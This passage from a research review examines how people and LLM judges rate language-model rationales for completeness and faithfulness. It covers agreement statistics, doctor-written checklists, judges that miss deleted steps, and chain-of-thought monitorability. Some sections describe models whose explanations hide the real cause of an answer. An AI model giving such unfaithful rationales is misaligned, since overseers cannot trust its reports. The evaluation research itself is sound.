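- The first rater answers yes 75% of the time and the second 70%. If they were answering at random at those rates, both would answer yes with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, and both no with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60.
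- Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally call values between about 0.2 and 0.4 "fair". In this example, the raters disagree about one rationale in four.

This calculation is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two. Krippendorff's alpha, which Wiegreffe and colleagues used, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat "not enough" versus "too much" as a bigger disagreement than "not enough" versus "enough".

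All these measures can be low despite high agreement when nearly every rating is the same. Suppose two raters check the grammar of 100 rationales. Both accept 96, and each finds fault with two that the other accepts. They agree 96% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02. In an actual study, raters found nearly all of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations grammatical, and alpha for grammar was −0.01. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which reports a kappa of 0.31 for ratings of explanations about which laws apply to a case, cautions that kappa can mislead. A low value shows that the raters did not reliably tell the rationales apart, which can happen because the rationales hardly differed.

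Pooling properties can make agreement look higher than it is on the individual properties. For GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues report an alpha of 0.38 across all seven properties together, but the average of the seven separate values is only about 0.24. The pooled figure is higher because it also counts raters' easy agreement that grammar scores are high and scores for new information are low. A single agreement figure for a whole questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that raters agree on completeness.

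### Two attempts to rate completeness

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) built a system in which one language model writes a rationale for each answer option and a smaller model uses the rationales to choose an answer. They had people compare 100 generated rationales for CommonsenseQA with human-written ones. They adapted their rating questions from those of Wiegreffe and colleagues, but had raters judge all five properties on a three-point scale. For completeness, they asked "Does the Explanation provide enough information to justify the answer?" The scores below are out of 1.

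| Property | Human rationales | Generated rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Grammar | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| New information | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Support for the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The generated and human rationales differ by at most 0.03 on the first four properties, but by 0.17 on completeness. Without the completeness question, the generated rationales would have looked as good as the human ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the instructions, which asked the human writers to be comprehensive.

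Fleiss' kappa was 0.34 for the whole evaluation. Wang and colleagues don't report kappa for each property or say how many people rated each rationale, so readers can't tell how well the raters agreed on completeness. If they calculated kappa by pooling the properties, agreement on completeness could have been well below 0.34.

Low agreement makes the score of any single rationale unreliable, but it affects an average over 100 rationales less. If one rater is strict and another lenient, and both rate rationales of each kind, their differences mostly cancel out in the comparison. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) relies on a similar argument. Five people rated explanations for 30 news claims, and alpha was 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was but only 0.10 for how informative it was. The paper argues that the raters still ranked the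 competing methods in a reasonably stable order. But averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the raters make. For example, if every adult fills in the link between "our only star" and the sun without noticing, adding more adult raters will not reveal that the rationale omits it.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' question about the amount of information produced a puzzling result. Coding "not enough" as −1, "enough" as 0 and "too much" as 1, the average ratings and the agreement were:

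| Explanations | Average rating | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | 0.21 |
| CoS-E (human) | −0.5 | 0.08 |
| ECQA (human) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| e-SNLI (human) | −0.1 | 0.04 |

Raters scored GPT-3's explanations slightly below "enough" information and ECQA's human-written explanations halfway between "enough" and "too much". The same ECQA explanations scored 0.82 on completeness in PINTO. The two results are compatible because an explanation with too much information also has enough.

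ECQA required explanations to say why the other options were wrong as well as why the answer was right. For example, one question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The answer is "meow", and one of the rejected options is "see king". The ECQA explanation says that a cat can meow but "cannot see the king", which seems irrelevant to someone who sees only the question and the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that hiding the other options may be why raters often found ECQA's explanations too long. If so, raters in their study penalized explanations for refutation completeness. Researchers who care about refutations need to show raters every option and ask about each one.

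Asking raters whether an explanation is acceptable doesn't replace asking them whether it is complete. Raters' judgments of acceptability correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with the amount of information (0.16) or with whether the explanation added anything new (0.05). Some of the explanations that people accept will therefore be well written but contain little information.

### Testing whether a rationale changes someone's answer

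Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured what people could do with a rationale instead of what they thought of it. Five people answered a question, read a model's rationale for it and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer before and after, and sorted the rationales into three groups:

- useful, if the answer was wrong before and right after
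- not useful, if the answer was wrong after
- unsure, if the answer was right both times

They used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA because people find these questions hard enough to need help. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, a family of smaller models.

| Dataset | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.83% | 35.00% | 47.16% |
| OpenBookQA | 15.26% | 54.88% | 29.85% |

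Fewer than one rationale in five corrected a wrong answer. The "not useful" group combines rationales that failed to help with rationales that led people to abandon a correct answer, so the table does not show how many were harmful. More accurate models did not necessarily give more useful rationales. On StrategyQA, T5-Large answered 67% of questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%, but 20.3% of GPT-3's rationales were useful, compared with 15.1% of T5-Large's. Similarity to a gold rationale was also almost unrelated to usefulness.

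This measure is less subjective than asking whether there is "enough" information, because the questions have correct answers. People also agreed more on the answers after reading a rationale. On StrategyQA, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with GPT-3's rationales and to 0.24 with T5-Large's. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and a rationale can be useful without being complete or even true. One StrategyQA question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's rationale dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Both dates are wrong, but they point to the correct answer, "yes", so the rationale counted as useful. Conversely, a complete rationale would count only as "unsure" if most of its readers already knew the answer.

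A rationale can also be useful just because it reveals the answer. Joshi and colleagues partly addressed this by showing people the original rationale and testing them on related questions. For example, one original question asks whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and the gold rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The related question asks whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Readers can work out from the areas that the answer is "no", but knowing only that the first answer was "yes" doesn't help and may mislead them. Useful rationales tended to help with related questions, and those in the "not useful" group often made people's answers worse. This comes closer to testing evidential completeness, because readers need the evidence, not just the original answer.

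Joshi and colleagues also had five people rate each StrategyQA rationale on eight properties, including grammar, factual validity, novelty and whether it gave away the answer. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict whether a rationale would be useful. Completeness was not among the eight, so the study can't show whether human ratings of completeness would have predicted usefulness better.

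### What a rater needs to know

What a rater needs besides the rationale depends on the property. The table gives the range of Krippendorff's alpha across the sets of explanations in each study. The range for Wiegreffe and colleagues includes two further sets, for which GPT-3 wrote several explanations per question and a trained filter selected the best.

| Property | What the rater must know | Alpha, Wiegreffe and colleagues | Alpha, Joshi and colleagues |
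|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | the language | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Factuality | the relevant facts, or where to check them | 0.18 to 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Support for the answer | the question and the answer | −0.12 to 0.68 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| New information | what the question and answer already state | −0.14 to 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Completeness | everything the answer depends on, what the intended reader already knows and, for refutations, the other options | 0.04 to 0.25 | not rated |

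The lowest alpha for grammar comes from GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, almost all of which were grammatical. Ratings of completeness, judged by the amount of information, did vary, but alpha never exceeded 0.25 in the seven sets. Alpha for whether an explanation supported the answer reached 0.68 in CoS-E, where many explanations were obviously irrelevant, and fell to around zero in the better-written human collections. Raters agree more easily when some rationales are terrible than when all of them are reasonable and they have to decide how much information is enough.

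Agreement between raters also depends on the question's wording and the scale. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had 48 people rate models' explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on five-point scales, with at least two people per explanation. Alpha was 0.71, far above most of the values in the table. But that figure covers both properties together, and a rationale can seem trustworthy and coherent while omitting a step. By contrast, when 12 participants rated 24 explanations of software failures in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), no explanation got a unanimous verdict on whether it was brief enough. Like brevity, completeness depends on how much a particular reader needs.

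Two studies of expert raters suggest that expertise alone isn't enough to judge completeness, even though an expert knows what a full answer should include. Both studies looked at models' longer answers, not rationales for multiple-choice questions.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports written by five models. Agreement (alpha) on completeness ranged from −0.071 to 0.077, depending on the model, about what random ratings would produce. The experts agreed somewhat more on relevance and factual accuracy. Alpha was calculated separately for each model, so the low values mean the experts could not consistently distinguish a model's fuller analyses from its thinner ones. The models may also have been too similar to tell apart, since their average completeness scores were all between 3.76 and 4.00.

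*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports much better agreement. With two annotators judging each item, alpha was 0.742 for completeness and 0.512 for factuality, although agreement is usually higher for factuality. This is probably because the annotators judged 328 pairs, each consisting of a model's response and one statement, and decided whether the response covered that statement instead of giving it an overall completeness score. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, including the subject, the number of raters and the scale. Still, the contrast between 0.742 and roughly zero suggests that specifying what to look for may matter more than recruiting experts. Someone still has to choose the statements, and the annotators' agreement does not show that the list was complete.

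### Why omissions are harder to notice than errors

Raters can see a false statement in a rationale and question it. Ramnath and colleagues give an example of an implausible rationale, "Less resistance implies that the item would be difficult to cut through." A reader can reject it without knowing anything else about the question. To notice an omission, a reader usually has to work out what a full argument would contain and compare the rationale with it.

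Readers can spot some omissions by comparing the rationale with the question, such as when the question asks about hypothermia on Venus and the rationale never mentions Venus. It is harder to notice that a rationale never says our only star is the sun, because readers who know this can fill it in from memory without realizing it. Readers who lack the background knowledge may sense that something is missing but be unable to say what, or they may accept a gap because they don't know that the answer depends on a further fact.

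The best-known experiment on unnoticed omissions appears in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), which studied diagrams that engineers use to list what can go wrong with a system. The diagram for a car that won't start had seven main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The researchers asked people to imagine 100 such failures and estimate how many belonged to each branch.

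People who saw the full diagram put about 8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 in total under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group saw a diagram without those three branches. Cars still fail for those reasons, so this group should have put about 8 + 39 = 47 cases under "all other problems". They put 14 there and assigned most of the missing cases to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics did better, but still raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

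It is less clear why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three explanations. The first is availability, where people don't think of causes they can't see. The second is ambiguity, where a dead starter motor, for example, might seem to belong under the battery or the engine if no better branch exists. The third is credibility, where people assume an official-looking diagram already includes everything important. These explanations suggest different remedies for people who rate rationales. If raters don't think of omitted facts, they need a list of things to look for. If they trust the text too much, a warning that some rationales are deliberately incomplete might help.

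The experiment gives good reason to suspect that people underestimate what a rationale leaves out, but does not prove it. The participants estimated how often cars fail for various reasons, and nobody asked them whether the diagram was complete. Asking raters to choose between "not enough" and "enough" explicitly prompts them to look for gaps, which might make omissions easier to notice. A rationale is also only a few sentences long, and the question beside it offers clues about what it should cover.

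The rating studies provide only indirect evidence of whether raters notice omissions. In *PINTO*, raters scored generated rationales lower for completeness than human ones, so they noticed at least some missing information. Low agreement on the amount of information could mean that raters often missed omissions, or that they noticed every gap but disagreed about which ones mattered. In Kulesza and colleagues' small study of song recommendations, people barely distinguished unsound explanations from incomplete ones, which fits either possibility.

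Neither *PINTO* nor the studies by Wiegreffe and Joshi and their colleagues measured how often raters miss an omission, because none of them removed a known step from a rationale. To test this directly, researchers could take full arguments, such as the six-item one for the sun question, and delete one item from some copies, make the same item false in others and leave the rest intact. Raters who did not know which version they had would say whether anything was wrong and what it was. If they caught the false items more often than the missing ones, the difference would measure how much harder omissions are to notice. The intact copies would show how often raters report gaps that aren't there.

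## Checklists and model judges for finding omissions

Evaluators can give raters a checklist of the evidence a good rationale needs, so that raters don't have to work out for themselves what a full argument would contain. Alternatively, they can ask an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, how complete the rationale is, and give it a scale that describes each score but no checklist. Checklists matched expert opinion fairly well in the one large comparison described here. Judges without a checklist often give high scores to rationales with large gaps.

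### How a checklist works

Once an expert has listed the items, an evaluator splits the rationale into single claims and decides which items they supply. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), which covers models' reasoning about published medical cases, writes the resulting score as:

recall = |R ∩ T| / |R|

R is the set of reasons in the case report, and T is the set in the model's text. The bars mean "number of", so a model that gives half of the report's reasons scores 50%.

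Merging the three refutations into one item would shorten the earlier six-item checklist for the sun question to four items, with the three supporting facts unchanged. The table shows this shorter checklist applied to GPT-3's sentence and to an argument by elimination: "Sunshine will last for billions of years and costs nothing, and 'inferior' means nothing without a comparison, so only (d) is left."

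| Item | GPT-3's sentence | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Our only star is the sun | no | no |
| 2. The sun's energy is renewable | yes | no |
| 3. Renewable energy counts as reusable here | no | no |
| 4. Options (a), (b) and (c) are each wrong or worse | no | yes |
| Score | 25% | 25% |

GPT-3's sentence contains two claims. "The energy from the sun is renewable" satisfies item 2, and "the energy from the sun is reusable" only repeats option (d). A lenient evaluator might also tick item 3, reading "renewable and reusable" as linking the two ideas, and item 1, assuming everyone knows which star is meant. That would raise the score to 75%. Evaluators still have to make these judgments when they use a checklist, though the checklist makes them visible.

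Scores also depend on how the list is divided. With the original six items, GPT-3's sentence scores one out of six (17%) and the elimination argument scores three out of six (50%). The two rationales tied on the other list, although it contains the same evidence.

Splitting a rationale into claims helps an evaluator check what it says about a topic, not just whether it mentions it. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) had language models write reports on a separate model's predictions of who would develop dementia. He split each report into claims and labeled them by type, such as claims about whether a test result raised or lowered the predicted risk. His rule-based checker missed most errors about this direction, so he remeasured them with a language model.

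Kamalov also had a checklist that needed no expert judgment. He hid some of each patient's test results from the prediction model, so he knew which tests a report should describe as unavailable. The open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) acknowledged 48% of the missing tests without special instructions and 88% when the prompt named the missing tests. But asking for an item can also produce false mentions of it. When no tests were missing, 3% of the free-prose reports written under such instructions still described an available test as absent.

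### Checklists from doctors

In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and discuss how they reached a diagnosis or chose a treatment. GPT-4o turned the doctors' reasoning into checklists by summarizing each discussion and splitting it into steps. It also judged whether each step appeared in the tested model's response. Completeness is the share of checklist steps that GPT-4o found in the response.

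The table gives the results for diagnosis when models had all of the patient's test results. Factuality is the share of useful steps that were consistent with medical information from a web search. Efficiency is the share of all steps that contributed something new.

| Text scored | Completeness | Factuality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83% | 98% | 96% |
| QwQ | 80% | 84% | 71% |
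| DeepSeek-R1, answer | 78% | 95% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking text | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 75% | 95% | 94% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 75% | 97% | 93% |

Every model except QwQ gave almost entirely accurate responses, but all the models omitted between a sixth and a quarter of the doctors' steps. Completeness was lower for treatment plans, at 68% to 78%, and a factuality score alone would not have shown these omissions.

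DeepSeek-R1 appears twice because it writes a long "thinking" text and then an answer that contains its own step-by-step summary. The thinking text covered 91% of the doctors' steps and the summary only 78%, so the model had written down some steps that its summary left out. A low score for a rationale therefore does not show that the model failed to consider the missing evidence.

Longer texts also have an advantage on completeness. QwQ's responses contained the most padding, yet they had the second-highest completeness among the answers. Adding irrelevant steps doesn't lower completeness, so evaluators need a separate measure such as efficiency.

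Four people checked GPT-4o's decisions on samples of 100 cases and found that 90% of its completeness decisions were correct, compared with 99% for factuality. A 10% error rate is a concern when the best and worst answers differ by only 8 percentage points, even though averaging cancels some errors. The check also didn't establish that the lists were right. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that case reports may omit steps and that GPT-4o may have introduced errors when it reorganized them.

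Text written by professionals can be a poor reference for grading. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one of the two collections of notes, over half the discrepancies were missing facts.

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to write the checklists. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, contains 500 difficult questions from existing medical datasets. Two doctors independently wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the full rationale and one of the doctors' steps at a time, and gave a yes or no answer on whether the rationale supported that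 step.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the judge without the doctors' steps, so it had to estimate how many steps the question required and then how many of them the rationale covered. They compared the scores from both versions of the judge with experts' scores for rationales from twelve models.

| Scoring method | Models' average scores | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of models |
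|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | – | – |
| Judge with the doctors' steps | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

In the last two columns, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Without the doctors' steps, the judge gave every model a high score, and its scores were only weakly related to the experts' assessments of quality. With the steps, its scores were close to the experts', and it finished in 52 minutes, compared with about 62 hours for the experts.

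These results are strong evidence that a judge can match items to a rationale, but weaker evidence that the items were the right ones. Zhou and colleagues say in one description that the experts decided for themselves how many steps a question required, and in another that they looked for the steps already on the list. If the experts used the list, neither they nor the judge would have checked for steps missing from it.

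The judge still made mistakes. In one case, it credited a line of reasoning that appeared in the rationale but was later rejected. In another, it marked a step as missing when the experts thought the essential points were there. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Larger models gave one set of rationales average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small models gave the same rationales average scores between 0.70 and 0.89.

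A high checklist score doesn't mean the answer is correct. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, got the highest expert scores for its rationales (0.76) but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69%, but its rationales scored lower. A rationale can include most of the relevant medicine and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a model can answer correctly without writing down much of its reasoning.

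### When a rationale takes a different route

Like a gold rationale, a checklist based on one argument can penalize another that is just as good. The elimination argument about the sun scores 25% on the four-item list, even though ruling out every other option is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question. *MedCaseReasoning* measures only recall, because a case report may not include every good reason. This solves part of the problem, since a model loses no points for adding reasons that the report lacks, but it still loses points for giving those reasons instead of the report's.

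One solution is to list the items that each valid argument needs. For the sun question, a direct argument needs items 1, 2 and 3, and an elimination argument needs items 1 and 4. The evaluator scores a rationale against both lists and keeps the higher score. GPT-3's sentence then scores one out of three, and the elimination argument scores one out of two. If the elimination argument also included the fact that our only star is the sun, it would score two out of two. This method seems fairer, but it requires the experts to anticipate every good argument, and they will sometimes miss one.

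The other reply is to list only the items that no acceptable argument could leave out. This suits questions with a decisive fact, such as a test result that rules out a dangerous disease. It works badly for the sun question, where the two routes share only item 1. Both rationales would score zero on a one-item list, while an answer that said only "Our only star is the sun" would get full marks.

Experts or models also have to agree on which items are indispensable. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of facts from medical consultations, their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). With written grading instructions, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts. The instructions probably account for much of the improvement, but it is hard to say how much because the models and facts also changed.

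In formal logic, an evaluator can check a solution without comparing it to a reference. *LogicGraph* (2026) is a benchmark of logic problems that can have several valid solutions, and its verifier checks whether each step follows from the premises cited for it. Everyday science is harder to check this way because someone would first have to turn statements like "renewable energy counts as reusable" into formal rules.

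### Scoring coverage without a list

Writing checklists takes expert time, so researchers would like a judge that needs only the question and the rationale. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) provide a scale from 0 to 4 for "coverage". The judge considers whether someone with the asker's expertise could follow the chain of thought to the answer without supplying any nontrivial step. Their examples are about finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

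| Score | What the text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the necessary steps | gibberish |
| 1 | just a few relevant ideas and steps | – |
| 2 | some steps, with several important ones missing | "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." |
| 3 | most of the necessary steps | all the arithmetic, without the Pythagorean theorem |
| 4 | all of the necessary steps | the theorem and the arithmetic |

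Specifying the reader is better than asking whether there is "enough" information. But the scale is generous, because the example that scores 2 never explains where the 25 comes from, and working that out is most of the problem.

A special rule for multiple-choice questions gives a text a 4 if it includes an open statement that the model picked an option at random. Emmons and colleagues reason that such a text omits nothing about how the model chose, and they advise checking that random guesses are rare. Anyone using the scale to measure evidential completeness should drop this rule, because "I guessed (d)" contains no evidence for (d).

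To test the scale, Emmons and colleagues deleted growing portions of a worked chemistry solution and refined the judge's instructions until its scores matched their expectations. They then tested the judge on a larger set of chains of thought, removing random paragraphs, a step that a model had identified as important, or the entire text. Average scores fell as expected, which shows that the judge responds to missing text, but a judge could pass this test and still be far too lenient. Emmons and colleagues also point out that the judge's own abilities determine which steps it treats as safe to skip.

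### Deleting steps from correct solutions

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this scale more systematically. They took 450 solutions to competition-style math problems from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for every step. They kept only solutions in which annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

They then deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution, which runs from 30% to 90% of the way through. For a 13-step solution, this region is steps 4 to 11. By their formula, the lowest deletion rate removes one of those eight steps and the highest removes six, leaving two steps between the opening and the ending.

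Three judges scored the cut solutions: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4.1 also produced reference scores with access to the original solution and the deleted steps. The table gives the average scores out of 4.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
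| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps removed, the judges' average scores were still close to 3, which is supposed to mean most of the necessary steps are there. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a 3 or 4 to 75% of these solutions, and the other two judges did so for about 57%.

The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more content. At the highest deletion rate, the rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At the lowest rate, DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation was about zero, because it gave the maximum score to 95% of the solutions.

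These numbers are limited because GPT-4.1 was both a judge and the source of the reference scores. "Too lenient" here means more lenient than GPT-4.1 was when it could see the deletions. Mittal and Arike found little sign of self-preference, since o4-mini's averages were closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's. But seeing a list of deleted steps could have made GPT-4.1 too harsh, and checking that would require human scores.

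Second, they chose the deleted steps at random, so some may have been useful but not essential. If a solution goes from 3x = 12 to x = 4 without mentioning division by 3, most readers can follow it, and a 4 may be the right score. This is a good defense of high scores when 10% of the steps are deleted, but it is less convincing at 70%, where most of the middle of a competition-level solution would have to be dispensable.

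GPT-4.1's two sets of scores are still useful to compare. At the highest deletion rate, it gave an average score of 2.95 when it was given only the shortened solution and 2.17 when it was also shown what had been deleted. Similarly, on MedThink-Bench, the same judge was far more critical once it had the doctors' steps.

### Inserted errors

Mittal and Arike also tested whether the judges could find a false step. A language model rewrote one middle step of each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". In the first test, a judge saw the preceding steps and decided whether the next one followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to find the first bad step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests with the original solutions to count false alarms.

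| Result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: rejected the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: rejected the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was one | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: identified the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was none | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

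The judges did well when they had a particular step to check, although DeepSeek-V3.1 owed some of its lead to rejecting nearly 30% of the correct steps. They were much less reliable with whole solutions. GPT-4.1 reported an error in more than half of the solutions that had none. The same models overlooked missing steps when rating coverage but reported nonexistent errors when asked to look for errors, so leniency alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

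The two kinds of task are hard to compare directly, because one uses a five-point scale and the other requires identifying a specific error. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task, and better prompts might help. They call both kinds of defect unfaithfulness, but their tests examine the written argument, not what caused the model's answer.

### Newer judges, and judges that work from a list

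GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, so newer judges might do better. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from solutions to grade-school math problems and tested whether four open-weight models would accept them. The models accepted between 78% and 99% of these solutions. The largest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, rejected only 5% of them, compared with 29% of solutions containing an invented fact.

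Madiraju asked the judges whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, so accepting a solution was reasonable if the reader could easily infer the missing step. One of the small models also accepted nearly every solution. The models he tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results don't show how the best current judges would perform.

In one case from *LogicGraph*, LLM judges missed an important omission. The solution needed the rule that anything that is "operational" and one of the "dispensers" is "controlled", but it cited only the two facts before drawing the conclusion. The formal verifier rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it, perhaps because they supplied the rule themselves.

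Fox and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how to correct this, using notes of medical consultations instead of rationales. They removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered a fact in others, then had eight versions of an LLM judge compare each note with the transcript. The judges scored the flawed note lower than the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%.

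This weakness may be specific to models. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The studies of human raters described earlier lacked this kind of comparison. However, a doctor checking a note against a consultation has a clearer idea of what should be there than someone reading a rationale.

Rewording the prompt, taking a vote among several judgments and optimizing the prompt automatically did not make the judges reliable. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A system that did this in separate stages caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation tools,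 but these results would do little to promote such tools, since both methods missed most of the omissions.

Applying this method to rationales is harder because there is no transcript to take the list from. For the sun question, a judge would have to come up with the necessary facts itself, and it might easily leave out obvious ones, such as that the sun is our only star.

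## Why reading a rationale does not show whether it is faithful

A checklist works for evidential completeness because the person checking can judge it from the question, the relevant facts and the rationale. Faithfulness also depends on how the model reached its answer, which a reader can't see.

### The argument against human ratings

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgments of an explanation's quality out of any evaluation of its faithfulness. Their reasoning takes only a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

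1. A rationale is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer.
2. A rater sees the question, the rationale and the answer, but not the process.
3. A rater who already understood the process would not need the rationale.
4. A rater who does need it therefore has nothing to compare it with, and can only report how convincing it is.
5. So the rating measures plausibility, whatever the rating form calls it.

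If people can't judge faithfulness by reading a rationale, researchers can't train a faithfulness detector on human labels either, because the labels would come from the same unreliable judgments. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing rationales with human-written answers, because those answers reflect what people think a model should do.

In their follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of a convincing explanation that hides the real cause. An imaginary system labels the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative. One component selects words from the review, and a second classifies the review from those words alone. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people rarely give a country's name as their reason for disliking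 a film. So it selects "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label, but a reader who saw only the highlighted word would approve of the explanation.

Reading the rationale more carefully would not solve the problem. In the earlier example, GPT-3 wrote the same sentence about the sun whether renewable energy or a professor's opinion had decided the answer, so anyone judging faithfulness from the text alone would be wrong in one of the two cases.

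### What the text can reveal

A rater can compare the parts of a rationale with each other and with the answer, so the argument goes too far in saying that a rater has nothing to compare it with. If a rationale argues for (a) and the model then answers (d), the written argument did not lead to (d), at least not in the way it appears to. A rater would also not mistake text unrelated to the question for the model's grounds. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write such irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers.

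Reading a rationale can sometimes reveal that it is unfaithful, but can't establish that it is faithful. A contradiction is evidence of unfaithfulness if it appears more often in unfaithful rationales than in faithful ones. Suppose half of a model's rationales are unfaithful, and 20% of those contain a contradiction, compared with 5% of the faithful ones. A rationale with a contradiction then has an 80% chance of being unfaithful, while one without a contradiction still has a 46% chance, down only slightly from 50%. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic for a contradiction to be much stronger evidence than its absence, as long as most unfaithful rationales read smoothly.

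Even the 80% figure depends on how often faithful rationales contain contradictions, and measuring that requires experiments on the model. A rationale that contradicts itself might still be faithful if the model's reasoning was confused.

People agree well about faults they can see in the text. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), three annotators judged whether a model's final answer was consistent with its chain of thought in each of 600 examples, and their agreement was strong. The paper calls this property "reasoning-answer faithfulness", but a model that chose its answer first and then wrote reasoning to fit it would also pass.

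Readers can also find mistakes in an argument. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual question answering and logic, and showed its work in six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it had answered correctly in every format. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts and asked participants to find the faulty step.

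| Format | Picked the step with the planted error | Reported an error in an intact text | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common answer from five chains | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
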